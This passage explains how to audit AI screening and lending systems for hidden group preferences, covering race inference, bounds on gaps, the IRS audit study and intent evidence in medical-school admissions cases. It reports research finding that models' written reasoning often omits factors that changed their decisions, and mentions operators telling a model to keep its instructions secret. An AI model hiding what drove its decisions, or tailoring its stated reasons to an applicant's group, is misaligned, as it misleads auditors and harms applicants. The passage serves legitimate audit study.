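Every method described so far, except the paired test, requires the auditor to know each applicant's group. The economists in the admissions cases usually did, because about 93% of applicants to Harvard and 95% of applicants to UNC reported their race or ethnicity. Arcidiacono and colleagues treated the rest as a separate group. Operators of AI systems often know much less. Most pymetrics applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups studied, and some lenders have no record of race because the law stops them from asking.

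### Rules on collecting the data

American mortgage lenders are allowed to record applicants' race. According to a 2020 revision of *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), lenders could not collect it for other products, such as credit cards, car loans and student loans. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) mentions an exception that let lenders invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily, for compliance checks only. A ban on collecting race keeps it from the people and software making the decision, but it also leaves an auditor with no groups to compare.

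Employers have more freedom to ask applicants about their race and sex, and many do so on a voluntary form. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 call on employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each race and sex. If federal agencies withdraw the guidelines, employers will have less reason to ask.

European Union law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as race, religion and health. An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 gives companies a specific legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software, may do this only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not achieve the same aim. The same package of amendments postponed many duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according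 to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Governments can also compel organizations to report group data, but an American attempt to do this with colleges has gone badly. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect admissions data by race. The department's new survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), covers selective four-year colleges. They must report how many people of each race and sex applied, got in and enrolled, broken down by test scores, grades and family income, for the current year and the previous six.

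In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the department from enforcing the survey against public colleges in 17 states. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, found that the department could lawfully collect such data and act on signs of discrimination, but had introduced the survey in a "rushed and chaotic manner." Three weeks later the judge extended the order to roughly 178 more colleges, including Harvard, according to Higher Ed Dive. The law firm Ogletree notes that the survey still applies to colleges outside the lawsuit.

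Many colleges do not have the data. Alonso (2026), in *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome*, reports that only 17% of 596 surveyed institutions had all seven years of undergraduate records. Some had not kept data on applicants who never enrolled, including everyone they rejected. Broad categories can also hide a preference. Garcia (2026), in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges*, objects that "Hispanic or Latino" combines different groups, so a preference for one could offset a penalty against another.

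Even complete answers would give an auditor only counts. The auditor could compare admission rates by race among applicants with similar test scores, much like the decile tables for Harvard, but could not run a regression that accounts for the rest of each file. Such a regression requires data on individual applicants, which the Justice Department sued Harvard to obtain in February 2026. A judge dismissed the suit in November because the government had not shown that it had completed the steps required before suing. Quinn (2026) reports in *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now* that the department plans to refile.

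### Estimating group from a name and an address

An auditor without group data can estimate each applicant's group from other information. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and where people live. The federal consumer finance regulator used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, and the bank settled for $98 million.

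BISG starts with the share of people who belong to each group, then uses Bayes' rule to update it:

P(B | surname, address) = P(B) × P(surname | B) × P(address | B) / [P(B) × P(surname | B) × P(address | B) + P(A) × P(surname | A) × P(address | A)]

In the screening example, 40% of applicants belong to B. Suppose an applicant has a surname shared by 0.3% of B and 0.1% of A, and lives in a neighborhood that is home to 2% of B and 1% of A. The calculation for B is 0.4 × 0.003 × 0.02 = 0.000024, and for A it is 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000006. The applicant's probability of belonging to B is therefore 0.000024 / (0.000024 + 0.000006), or 80%. The surname alone would give 67%, and the address alone 57%.

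Multiplying the two figures assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. This fails if, for example, members of B with a particular surname tend to live near their relatives. The method would then count much of the same evidence twice, and its probability estimates would be too close to 0 or 1.

A newer method is to have a language model estimate each applicant's group from clues in the whole résumé, as in Chen and Xiao's experiment. But the AI system under audit reads the same résumé, which can distort the audit's results.

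### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose the auditor's method labels 80% of group B's members and 10% of group A's members as B, and that its mistakes are unrelated to who advanced. In the highly qualified band, it would label 80 members of B and 30 members of A as B. Mixing the groups this way makes their selection rates look more alike than they are.

| Band | Advanced, labeled A | Advanced, labeled B | Measured gap | True gap |
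|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highly qualified | 176 of 290 (60.7%) | 74 of 110 (67.3%) | 6.6 points | 10 points |
| Less qualified | 39 of 330 (11.8%) | 51 of 270 (18.9%) | 7.1 points | 10 points |

When mistakes are unrelated to decisions, the measured gap follows a simple formula:

measured gap = true gap × (share of those labeled B who belong to B − share of those labeled A who belong to B)

For highly qualified applicants, that is 10 × (80/110 − 20/290), or 6.6 points. The measured preference is still in the right direction, but an auditor would need roughly twice as many applicants to detect it as reliably.

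An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them without finding out who was mislabeled. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses this approach, called quantification, to estimate the size of each group rather than each person's membership. In the simplest version, the auditor counts the labels among the people who advanced and solves for the number who really belong to B. In the less qualified band, 90 people advanced and 51 of them were labeled B. If *x* of the 90 really belong to B, then 0.8*x* + 0.1(90 − *x*) = 51, so *x* is 60, the true number. The same calculation for the rejected applicants gives 240 members of B, and the corrected counts show the 10-point gap again.

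This correction assumes that the error rates are the same among people who advanced and people who did not, but they may differ. Members of B whom the method mislabels as A may live in richer neighborhoods, where better schools gave them strengths that the two qualification bands don't capture. They would then advance more often than other members of B, and labeling them A would hide part of the preference.

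Inferred labels can also make the measured preference too large. Suppose the AI system favors people with names and neighborhoods typical of B, and the auditor uses the same traits to assign labels. Members of B without those traits get no advantage and are labeled A, while members of A with them get the advantage and are labeled B.

The table shows both possibilities for the less qualified band. In every row, the method mislabels 60 members of B and 30 members of A, and the true preference for B is 10 points.

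| Mistakes in the labels | Mislabeled members of B who advanced | Mislabeled members of A who advanced | Measured preference for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated to decisions | 12 of 60 | 3 of 30 | 7.1 points |
| Hide the preference | 20 of 60 | 1 of 30 | 0.3 points |
| Exaggerate the preference | 4 of 60 | 6 of 30 | 14.5 points |

Moving a handful of people between groups can make the preference nearly disappear or look about 50% larger. An auditor who knows only how accurately the method assigns groups overall cannot tell these cases apart.

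### Hard labels and probability weights

The auditor can use estimated probabilities in two ways. With hard labels, the auditor assigns a person to a group if the probability is above some threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and often leaves out anyone who falls short. With probability weights, the auditor counts each person partly in each group, so someone with an 80% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.8 of a member of B and 0.2 of a member of A.

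Chen and colleagues show why the two methods err differently, using an invented town with two neighborhoods and 100 people in each of two groups. Everyone in one neighborhood has a high income, and everyone in the other has a low income. The high-income neighborhood has 70 members of group 1 and 30 of group 2, while the low-income neighborhood has 30 of group 1 and 70 of group 2. The auditor knows only where people live, so hard labels put everyone in the high-income neighborhood in group 1 and everyone in the low-income neighborhood in group 2.

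The first two lenders in the table come from their paper. The second approves 70% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 in the rich neighborhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The third lender is the same as the second, but with the preference reversed.

| Lender | True gap in favor of group 1 | Hard labels | Probability weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everyone with a high income and nobody else | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
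| Favors group 2 by 10 points at each income | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favors group 1 by 10 points at each income | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Hard labels exaggerate all three gaps, mainly because they turn a difference between neighborhoods into a difference between groups. Probability weights are exactly right for the first lender, which treats neighbors alike. For the other two, the error depends on how differently the lender treats members of the two groups who have the same estimated probability:

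weighted gap = true gap − (average covariance of decision and group among people with the same probability) / (variance of group)

In this formula, group is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. For the third lender, the covariance in each neighborhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021. The variance is 0.25, so the weighted gap is 8.4 points too small. For the second lender, the covariance is negative, and the weighted gap is 8.4 points too large.

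This makes a hidden preference hard to detect. The second and third lenders have opposite preferences, but their weighted gaps differ by only about 3 points. Controlling for income would not help, because everyone with the same income lives in the same neighborhood and has the same estimated probability. Surnames vary among neighbors, so they would help, but only to the extent that they distinguish the groups.

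Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew applicants' race. They estimated race from the census tract alone. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while probability weights understated them. The error with hard labels also depended on the probability threshold for assigning a label. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% left 63% of applicants unlabeled, up from 6.5%.

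### The range of gaps that fit the data

Kallus and his colleagues argue that when race is not recorded alongside decisions, an auditor should report a range for the gap between racial groups instead of a single number. The auditor has one dataset with decisions, names and addresses, and another with names, addresses and race, but cannot match the people in them. Many gaps are then compatible with both datasets, so any single estimate depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

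To see how wide the range can be, suppose the 600 less qualified applicants in the screening example live in two neighborhoods of 300 people each. East is 90% B and West is 90% A. The system advanced 57 people from East and 33 from West, as its true selection rates of 20% for B and 10% for A would produce.

East has 30 members of A, so between 27 and 57 of the 57 applicants who advanced there could belong to B. West has 30 members of B, so between 0 and 30 of the 33 who advanced there could belong to B. Altogether, between 27 and 87 of B's 300 members could have advanced.

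| | B's selection rate | A's selection rate | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fewest members of B advanced | 9% | 21% | 12 points in favor of A |
| Most members of B advanced | 29% | 1% | 28 points in favor of B |

So even in a highly segregated city, the auditor could not tell which group the system favors. In this example, the range rules out a preference for A only if each neighborhood is more than about 95% one group.

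The range is the narrowest that the data alone allow. Kallus and colleagues can narrow it further by adding assumptions, for example that selection rates change gradually between similar places. When the whole range lies on one side of zero, an opponent cannot blame the gap on how the auditor guessed people's race.

### Race and 148 million tax returns

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) got a much narrower range by using assumptions they could partly check. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They analyzed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.

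The probabilities averaged 12.2%, which matches the Black share of the population, but only 4.4% of taxpayers had a probability of at least 90%. An auditor who labeled taxpayers as Black only if they met that 90% threshold would therefore have missed most Black taxpayers.

The researchers instead used two estimates, the probability-weighted gap and the slope of a line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black. In the example of East and West, the selection rate rises from 11% to 19% as B's share of the neighborhood rises from 10% to 90%. Extending the line through these points to 0% and 100% gives the correct gap of 10 points, while probability weights give 6.4.

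The line is too steep if the system also favors East's residents for reasons unrelated to their group. The weighted gap is too small if the system favors members of B over neighbors with the same estimated probability. If the system does both, the actual gap lies between the two estimates.

| | Black taxpayers' audit rate, minus other taxpayers' |
|---|---:|
| Probability weights | 0.81 percentage points |
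| Slope of the line | 1.34 percentage points |

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, a large gap given an overall audit rate of only about 0.5%. Kallus and colleagues' method, which does not make the assumptions behind this estimate, could not even establish which group the IRS audited more often.

To check their assumptions, the researchers needed taxpayers whose race they knew. Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million tax records by name and address to voter registrations in North Carolina, where voters report their race. In this sample, Black taxpayers had higher audit rates than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and within each race audit rates rose with that probability. Both assumptions therefore held, and data from six other states gave similar results.

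The limits did not hold for every subgroup. Among North Carolina taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, the actual gap was slightly larger than the upper limit. An auditor using this method on job applicants should therefore check it separately for each type of job, which requires a sample of applicants whose group is known.

The study also shows how a gap can arise without anyone using race. Most of the gap came from people who claimed the tax credit, whom the IRS selects largely by an automated process that does not use race as an input. Within this group, Black taxpayers had higher audit rates than others who underreported their taxes by similar amounts. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other selection rules. A rule that looked for wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants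 at a higher rate, but a rule that looked for the most unpaid tax selected them at a lower rate. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the IRS's choice to focus on credits.

### Surveys, intermediaries and paired tests

An employer that can lawfully ask applicants about their group may find a voluntary survey simpler than estimating group membership, but sending the survey after decisions are made can distort the audit. Suppose 80% of the applicants who advanced reply, but only 40% of those who were rejected. Among the less qualified, replies would come from 24 members of A who advanced and 108 who were rejected, and from 48 members of B who advanced and 96 who were rejected. The selection rates would appear to be 18% for A and 33% for B, a gap of 15 points instead of the actual 10.

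The odds ratio would still be correct, at (48/96)/(24/108) = 2.25, because the low response from rejected applicants changes both groups' odds by the same factor. It would be wrong if rejection affected response differently in the two groups, for instance if rejected members of A were especially reluctant to answer. Asking everyone before the decision prevents rejection from affecting who answers, but some people will still decline, particularly if they fear that the answer will count against them.

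A trusted third party can hold the group data so that neither the operator nor the auditor sees anyone's race. The tax study used a somewhat similar arrangement, in which Treasury economists did the matching in a separate, protected environment and gave the other researchers anonymized results. For an AI hiring system, applicants could report their race to an independent body, which would combine this data with the employer's decisions and report only totals for each group. The weakness of this approach is the matching, because the tax researchers found a unique match for only 47% of the records, and people who are easy to match may differ from those who are not.

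Paired tests don't require recorded group data, because the auditor chooses which group each copy of an application suggests. They work even where the law forbids lenders from asking about race. But the auditor still needs actual or estimated group data to learn how real members of each group fare, including any effects of proxies.

The EU's new provision may make this distinction legally important. A company that only wants to know whether its software reacts to names could test it with invented applicants, so it would struggle to show that processing real people's race is strictly necessary. It would have a better case if it wanted to know whether the software disadvantages real applicants through proxies, because invented applications may not contain the same proxies.

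## From a measured gap to a finding of secret favouritism

An auditor who accuses an operator of secretly favoring a group is making five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The gap is real | Complete records, accurate group labels and a significance test |
| Legitimate factors do not explain it | A comparison of equally qualified applicants, without tainted controls |
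| Group membership, or a proxy chosen for it, causes the gap | A paired test, or a rewarded feature that has nothing to do with performance |
| Somebody intended the gap or knowingly kept it | Instructions, emails, or test results that the operator saw |
| The operator concealed it | A false statement, or a step taken to stop people finding out |

An auditor who is 90% sure of each of the five claims, assuming the earlier ones are true, is only 59% sure of all five. But an audit that fails to establish all five may still have found something illegal. A disparate-impact case does not require intent. Disparate treatment is unlawful whether or not anyone hides it, and Harvard lost its case over a use of race that it openly admitted.

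Statistics are most useful for the first three claims and are much weaker evidence of intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. As *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* quotes the decision, a policy is intentionally discriminatory only if officials chose it at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on a group. A legislature could have passed the same law, with the same hiring figures, either to reward veterans or to keep women out.

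### What internal documents add in admissions

In 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice used documents to argue that several medical schools had discriminated on purpose. Its *Justice Department Investigation Determines UCLA's Medical School Discriminated Based on Race* (2026) announced evidence that the school's leaders "intentionally selected applicants based on their race." According to the Miami Herald's *DOJ inquiry*, this evidence included internal emails, training materials and a "guiding principles" memo, which reportedly told committee chairs to ensure representation of applicants who "identify as BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color).

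The Washington Free Beacon's *Racial Discrimination Persists at UCLA Medical School as Federal Investigation Is Underway* quotes what appears to be the same memo, but in that article the instruction concerns the medical students who hold five of the 20 to 30 seats on the admissions committee. Choosing committee members by race could be illegal too, but it does not show that the committee chose applicants by race.

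Other documents are closer to the decisions. The Washington Free Beacon's *Justice Department Finds UCLA Medical School Discriminated Based on Race* describes a 2025 guidance document for the committee that lists race as a factor in admissions. If reviewers followed it when scoring applicants, it would be strong evidence of disparate treatment. The department also cites an email in which, by its account, the admissions director outlined "workarounds" to achieve "diversity goals." The email's importance depends on what the workarounds were, because recruiting at more colleges would be very different from scoring applicants differently by race.

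The department also alleges concealment. LAist's *Trump administration alleges UCLA medical school illegally uses race in admissions* quotes the department's claim that, to "conceal her true motive," the program's director promoted the theory that Black and Hispanic patients do better when the medical workforce is more diverse. LAist cites research supporting a version of this theory, including a 2018 study of Black men in Oakland, so an administrator could sincerely believe it. That belief would be a motive for a racial preference rather than a cover for one, but it would also be a weak defense, because using race as a means to a good end is still disparate treatment.

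UCLA says its medical school admits students on merit and complies with federal and state law. *DOJ alleges David Geffen School of Medicine illegally considered race in admissions* (Trautenberg, 2026) quotes a 2025 statement in which the University of California said it collects data on race only for statistical purposes. *Investigation Reveals UCLA Medical School Illegally Discriminates Against Whites and Asians* (Gahr, 2026) reports that in February a judge allowed the Justice Department to join a private lawsuit against the medical school. The court may examine the documents more fully in that case.

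A document is evidence of a preference only to the extent that a school with a preference would be more likely to produce it than a school without one. By that standard, some of the evidence in the U.S. Department of Justice's letter to Yale's medical school, *United States' April 11, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), has almost no value as evidence. The department cites a slide that contains only the words "Admissions post-SCOTUS" and infers that Yale told staff orally to keep using race. But a school telling its staff to obey the Supreme Court would need the same slide. The department also mentions documents that Yale withheld as legally privileged, including one labeled guidance on the consideration of race. Any university would have asked its lawyers about the ruling, whatever it planned to do.

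The emails from the medical school at UC San Diego are much stronger evidence. Before the ruling, the school let some out-of-state applicants with lower grades and scores go forward only if they belonged to an underrepresented minority. It later dropped that requirement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), a July letter to the school, quotes an email the admissions director sent two weeks before the ruling. The director calculated that about 550 minority applicants would fall into Group C, the lowest of three academic groups, and therefore recommended that the school "purposely select some students from Group C." The email gives a racial reason for a neutral-looking rule, which is the kind of evidence *Feeney* calls for.

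The school then put applicants who had described a hardship into separate batches within each academic group. Reviewers could guarantee interviews to eight people from each batch of 30 in Group A, six in Group B and three in Group C. Applicants with a hardship competed for those interviews only against one another. The department calls hardship a proxy for race, but applicants of any race can describe one, and the department published no figures on how many minority and other applicants received the label. It also did not compare interview rates by race within the hardship batches. The email is good evidence of what the director wanted, but it doesn't show how much the new system achieved it.

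The letter also states that reviewers could see applicants' race in two admissions cycles after the ruling. If so, the university's statement that it collected race only for statistics was inaccurate for that school. When the investigation began, UC San Diego said that it followed the law.

At UC Davis, the claim of secrecy is hard to support. The dean who said "that's how we skirted" the issue had also published the school's method, which scores applicants on eight measures of disadvantage, and the school presented it to more than 25 other medical programs. The U.S. Department of Justice's June letter to the school, *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), includes a slide showing a simulation in which underrepresented groups make up about 22% of applicants.

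| Rule for admitting the top 5% | Underrepresented groups' share of those admitted |
|---|---:|
| Grades and test scores only | 10.7% |
| Adjusted for disadvantage | 15.3% |
| With double the adjustment | 22.7% |

Doubling the adjustment because it closed the racial gap would mean using race to choose a rule that never mentions race. The slide shows that the researchers looked at that option, but not that the school adopted it. The department also quotes an email in which the dean opposed counting some Asian groups as underrepresented, partly because the school was "getting a little too much attention." The email suggests some wish to avoid scrutiny, but it was about how the school would report its numbers, and the method itself was published in a medical journal. UC Davis denies that its admissions practices are discriminatory.

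### The equivalent records for an AI system

An AI system leaves records that can serve the same purpose as these emails and memos. As in admissions, most of these records could also have an innocent explanation.

| Record | What would suggest intent | What could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that a language model receives with every application | An instruction to favor a group, or a proxy for it | A vague request to value diversity or cultural fit |
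| Training data choices | Dropping examples in order to raise one group's scores | Dropping past decisions that were themselves biased |
| Instructions to raters: the people whose judgments help train a model | Telling them to be more lenient with one group | Telling them to ignore accents |
| Score adjustments | Extra points for one group's members | Rescaling everyone's scores after a test changes |
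| Vendor contracts | A guaranteed share of selections for a group | A promise to monitor selection rates |

An auditor can take a suspicious line out of a system prompt and run the same applicants again, whereas a court can only interpret an old email. If group B's 10-point advantage in the screening example vanished without the line, the line caused it. If 8 points remained, most of the preference would have to come from somewhere else. The auditor might also find that an instruction to favor B had no effect, which would be evidence that someone intended a preference but not that the instruction produced one.

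Other choices leave no trace in the finished system. Suppose engineers build five equally accurate versions of a screening model, compare their selection rates by group, and keep the version that selects the most members of B. Nothing in the code mentions B, so an auditor who asks only for the current version would miss the evidence. It is in the test results and in the messages about which version to keep, much as the evidence at UC Davis was in a slide comparing the racial results of different weights.

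An operator that refuses to hand over such records may have no preference to hide. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* notes that companies often treat their training data as something like a trade secret, and an honest company may do so too. It would be stronger evidence of concealment if the operator assured customers that the system ignored group membership while its prompt said otherwise, gave the auditor a different version from the one in use, or told the model not to reveal its instructions. Arcuschin and colleagues' audit found most of the preferences they had planted alongside that last kind of instruction, so an operator cannot rely on it to keep a preference hidden.

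### A preference that nobody chose

The developer who trained the model or the employer who configured it might have intended the preference. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of text and from many people's judgments of its answers, and it can come to favor a group without anyone intending it.

An auditor can look for the source of the gap by testing the system in layers, starting with the developer's model and a plain prompt, then adding the vendor's settings and finally the employer's. This shows where the gap appears, but not always who is responsible. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, most of Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates appeared only after they added a description of the company. An employer who wrote such a description would have triggered most of the gap without intending to.

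The law also covers decisions made using an outside vendor. In the Workday case, the judge held in 2024 that the company could be liable under Title VII as an agent of the employers that used its software. That helps applicants decide whom to sue, but they would still have to prove intent in a disparate-treatment claim.

Lawyers disagree about whether a preference found only in the model can meet that requirement. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that AI systems have no intent to discriminate and that their opacity makes it very hard to infer a human's intent from what they do. They also doubt that courts would treat a model as classifying people by race if it only infers race from other data. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted a reason for excluding jurors as race-neutral even though it might remove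 a disproportionate number of Latinos. On this view, a gap that nobody chose is a matter for disparate-impact law. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst similarly think that, to meet the requirement, an employer would probably have to know how a model disadvantages a group and choose it for that reason.

The opposing argument starts with the words "because of" in Title VII. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court explained that a court can identify a cause by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A paired test works in much the same way. If an applicant advances under a man's name and fails under a woman's, sex was a cause of the decision, which the employer made by using the software. The weakness of this argument is that the employers in *Bostock* knew why they were firing people, while an employer may not know that its software reacts to names.

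Other scholars would bypass the question. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose treating AI systems as risky agents without intentions and holding people responsible for failing to train or supervise the systems with due care. Yavar Bathaee suggests negligence or strict liability, depending on the risk. These proposals could give rejected applicants a remedy without showing that a model meets the intent requirement, because they would replace that requirement.

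The argument that nobody intended the preference is strongest before anyone has tested the system. Once an employer has seen a paired test in which names change decisions, and keeps the system anyway, the preference is no longer an unnoticed accident. *Feeney* may not protect that employer, because the veterans' law did not refer to sex, whereas this system responds to the applicant's apparent group. An auditor should therefore record when the operator received the results and what it did next. Unfortunately, this gives operators a reason not to test, because one that never tests can keep saying it did not know.

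### When the written reasoning leaves the group out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is an unreliable account of why the model decided as it did, even though it resembles the internal memo an auditor would most like to have.

Karvonen and Marks found that the race and gender gaps in their hiring tests could persist when the models reasoned in writing, and that the written reasoning showed no sign of either bias. Arcuschin and colleagues designed their audit to find such omissions. It flagged a characteristic only if changing it significantly altered the model's decisions and the model did not generally cite it as a reason. The gaps in university admissions and lending described earlier met both conditions.

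Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models fail to mention something that influenced them, though not in hiring. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

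An omission of this kind does not necessarily show concealment by the operator or even by the model, since a model's account of what influenced it may be no more reliable than a person's. The trial judge in the Harvard case made the same allowance for admissions officers whose testimony she believed. A mention of the group also proves little, since a model might write that it is disregarding the applicant's name and then actually disregard it.

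The model's reasoning is more useful when an auditor compares it across the two copies of an application in a paired test. In the screening example, 110 applicants advanced only as members of B. Suppose the model calls the same two-year break from work a worrying gap when the applicant appears to belong to A and valuable time abroad when the applicant appears to belong to B. If this happens often, and much less often when the auditor reruns identical copies, the model is adjusting its reasons to fit the group. The auditor would learn how the preference works, even though neither explanation mentions A or B.

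### Correcting a gap without creating a preference

An operator who discovers a gap and tries to fix it may break the law in a different way. In the screening example, removing the preference for B and refilling all 340 places gave 236 places to A and 104 to B. B's impact ratio fell to 0.66, so the system no longer passed the four-fifths rule. To pass again, the operator would have to move about 15 places from A to B, which would restore part of the preference it had removed.

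*Ricci v. DeStefano* is the main authority against making that second change. White firefighters had qualified for promotion at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates, but the Court held that this gap was not strong enough evidence of likely liability to justify New Haven's discarding the exam results. Justice Antonin Scalia went further in a separate opinion, writing that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales."

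Banks and colleagues apply this reasoning to an employer whose screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. If the employer retrains the model on reweighted data to narrow the gap, a court could regard the retraining as a racial decision. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang concluded in 2020 that courts would probably treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as forms of affirmative action. The Court strengthened this argument in *SFFA* when it said that a racial advantage for some applicants disadvantages others.

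Banks and colleagues see a further warning in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026. Louisiana had added a second majority-Black congressional district after lower courts found that a map with only one probably violated the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court sharply narrowed when the Act calls for such a remedy, and emphasized evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues fear that the same logic, applied to employment, would let employers consider race only to counter intentional discrimination.

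There are good arguments for reading these cases more narrowly. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out the results after candidates had studied for months and taken the exam, whereas a developer who changes a model before anyone applies takes away nothing that people have already earned. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. *SFFA* concerned admissions officers who gave weight to an individual applicant's race, but a developer can use race to test and correct a model that is never given any applicant's race. Pauline Kim argues for this reason that such corrections do not classify people by race.

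*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* also argues for a narrow reading. About 82% of the AI discrimination bills in its survey regulate a system's results, usually by requiring tests or audits, and it warns that a ban on acting on such results could force people to accept a biased system once it is in use. It considers an exception for AI as one solution, but a rule that let employers correct their software and not their human recruiters would be hard to defend, particularly when both take part in the same decision.

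Whether a correction is open to objection depends largely on what it does. Making a system ignore names ends a difference in treatment, and even someone who wants strictly colorblind law has little reason to object. Dropping a feature that does not predict performance makes selection more accurate, whichever group gains. But since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests, which probably include AI screening scores. So an employer could not simply add points to B's scores to reach an impact ratio of 0.8.

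Retraining on reweighted data could correct a bias or introduce a new preference. If past recruiters underrated members of B, giving less weight to the recruiters' worst decisions could bring the model closer to treating equally qualified people alike. If the developer keeps changing the weights until the selection rates match, the model may end up favoring B. The same is true of systems that adjust results afterwards. In 2022 the federal government accused Meta of discriminating by race in how it delivered housing advertisements, and Meta agreed to add a second system that rebalances who sees them. An auditor can judge any of these changes by comparing how equally qualified members of A and B are treated before and after it, and should object to a new preference for either group.

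The operator should keep those comparisons, with a dated explanation of each change, because the bare record of a correction can look like evidence of favoritism. Engineers compare versions of a model by race whether they are removing a preference or adding one. In its letter to UC Davis, the Justice Department already treats a similar practice as incriminating, objecting that the University of California adopts race-neutral admissions measures and then judges them by the racial makeup of the students they bring in.
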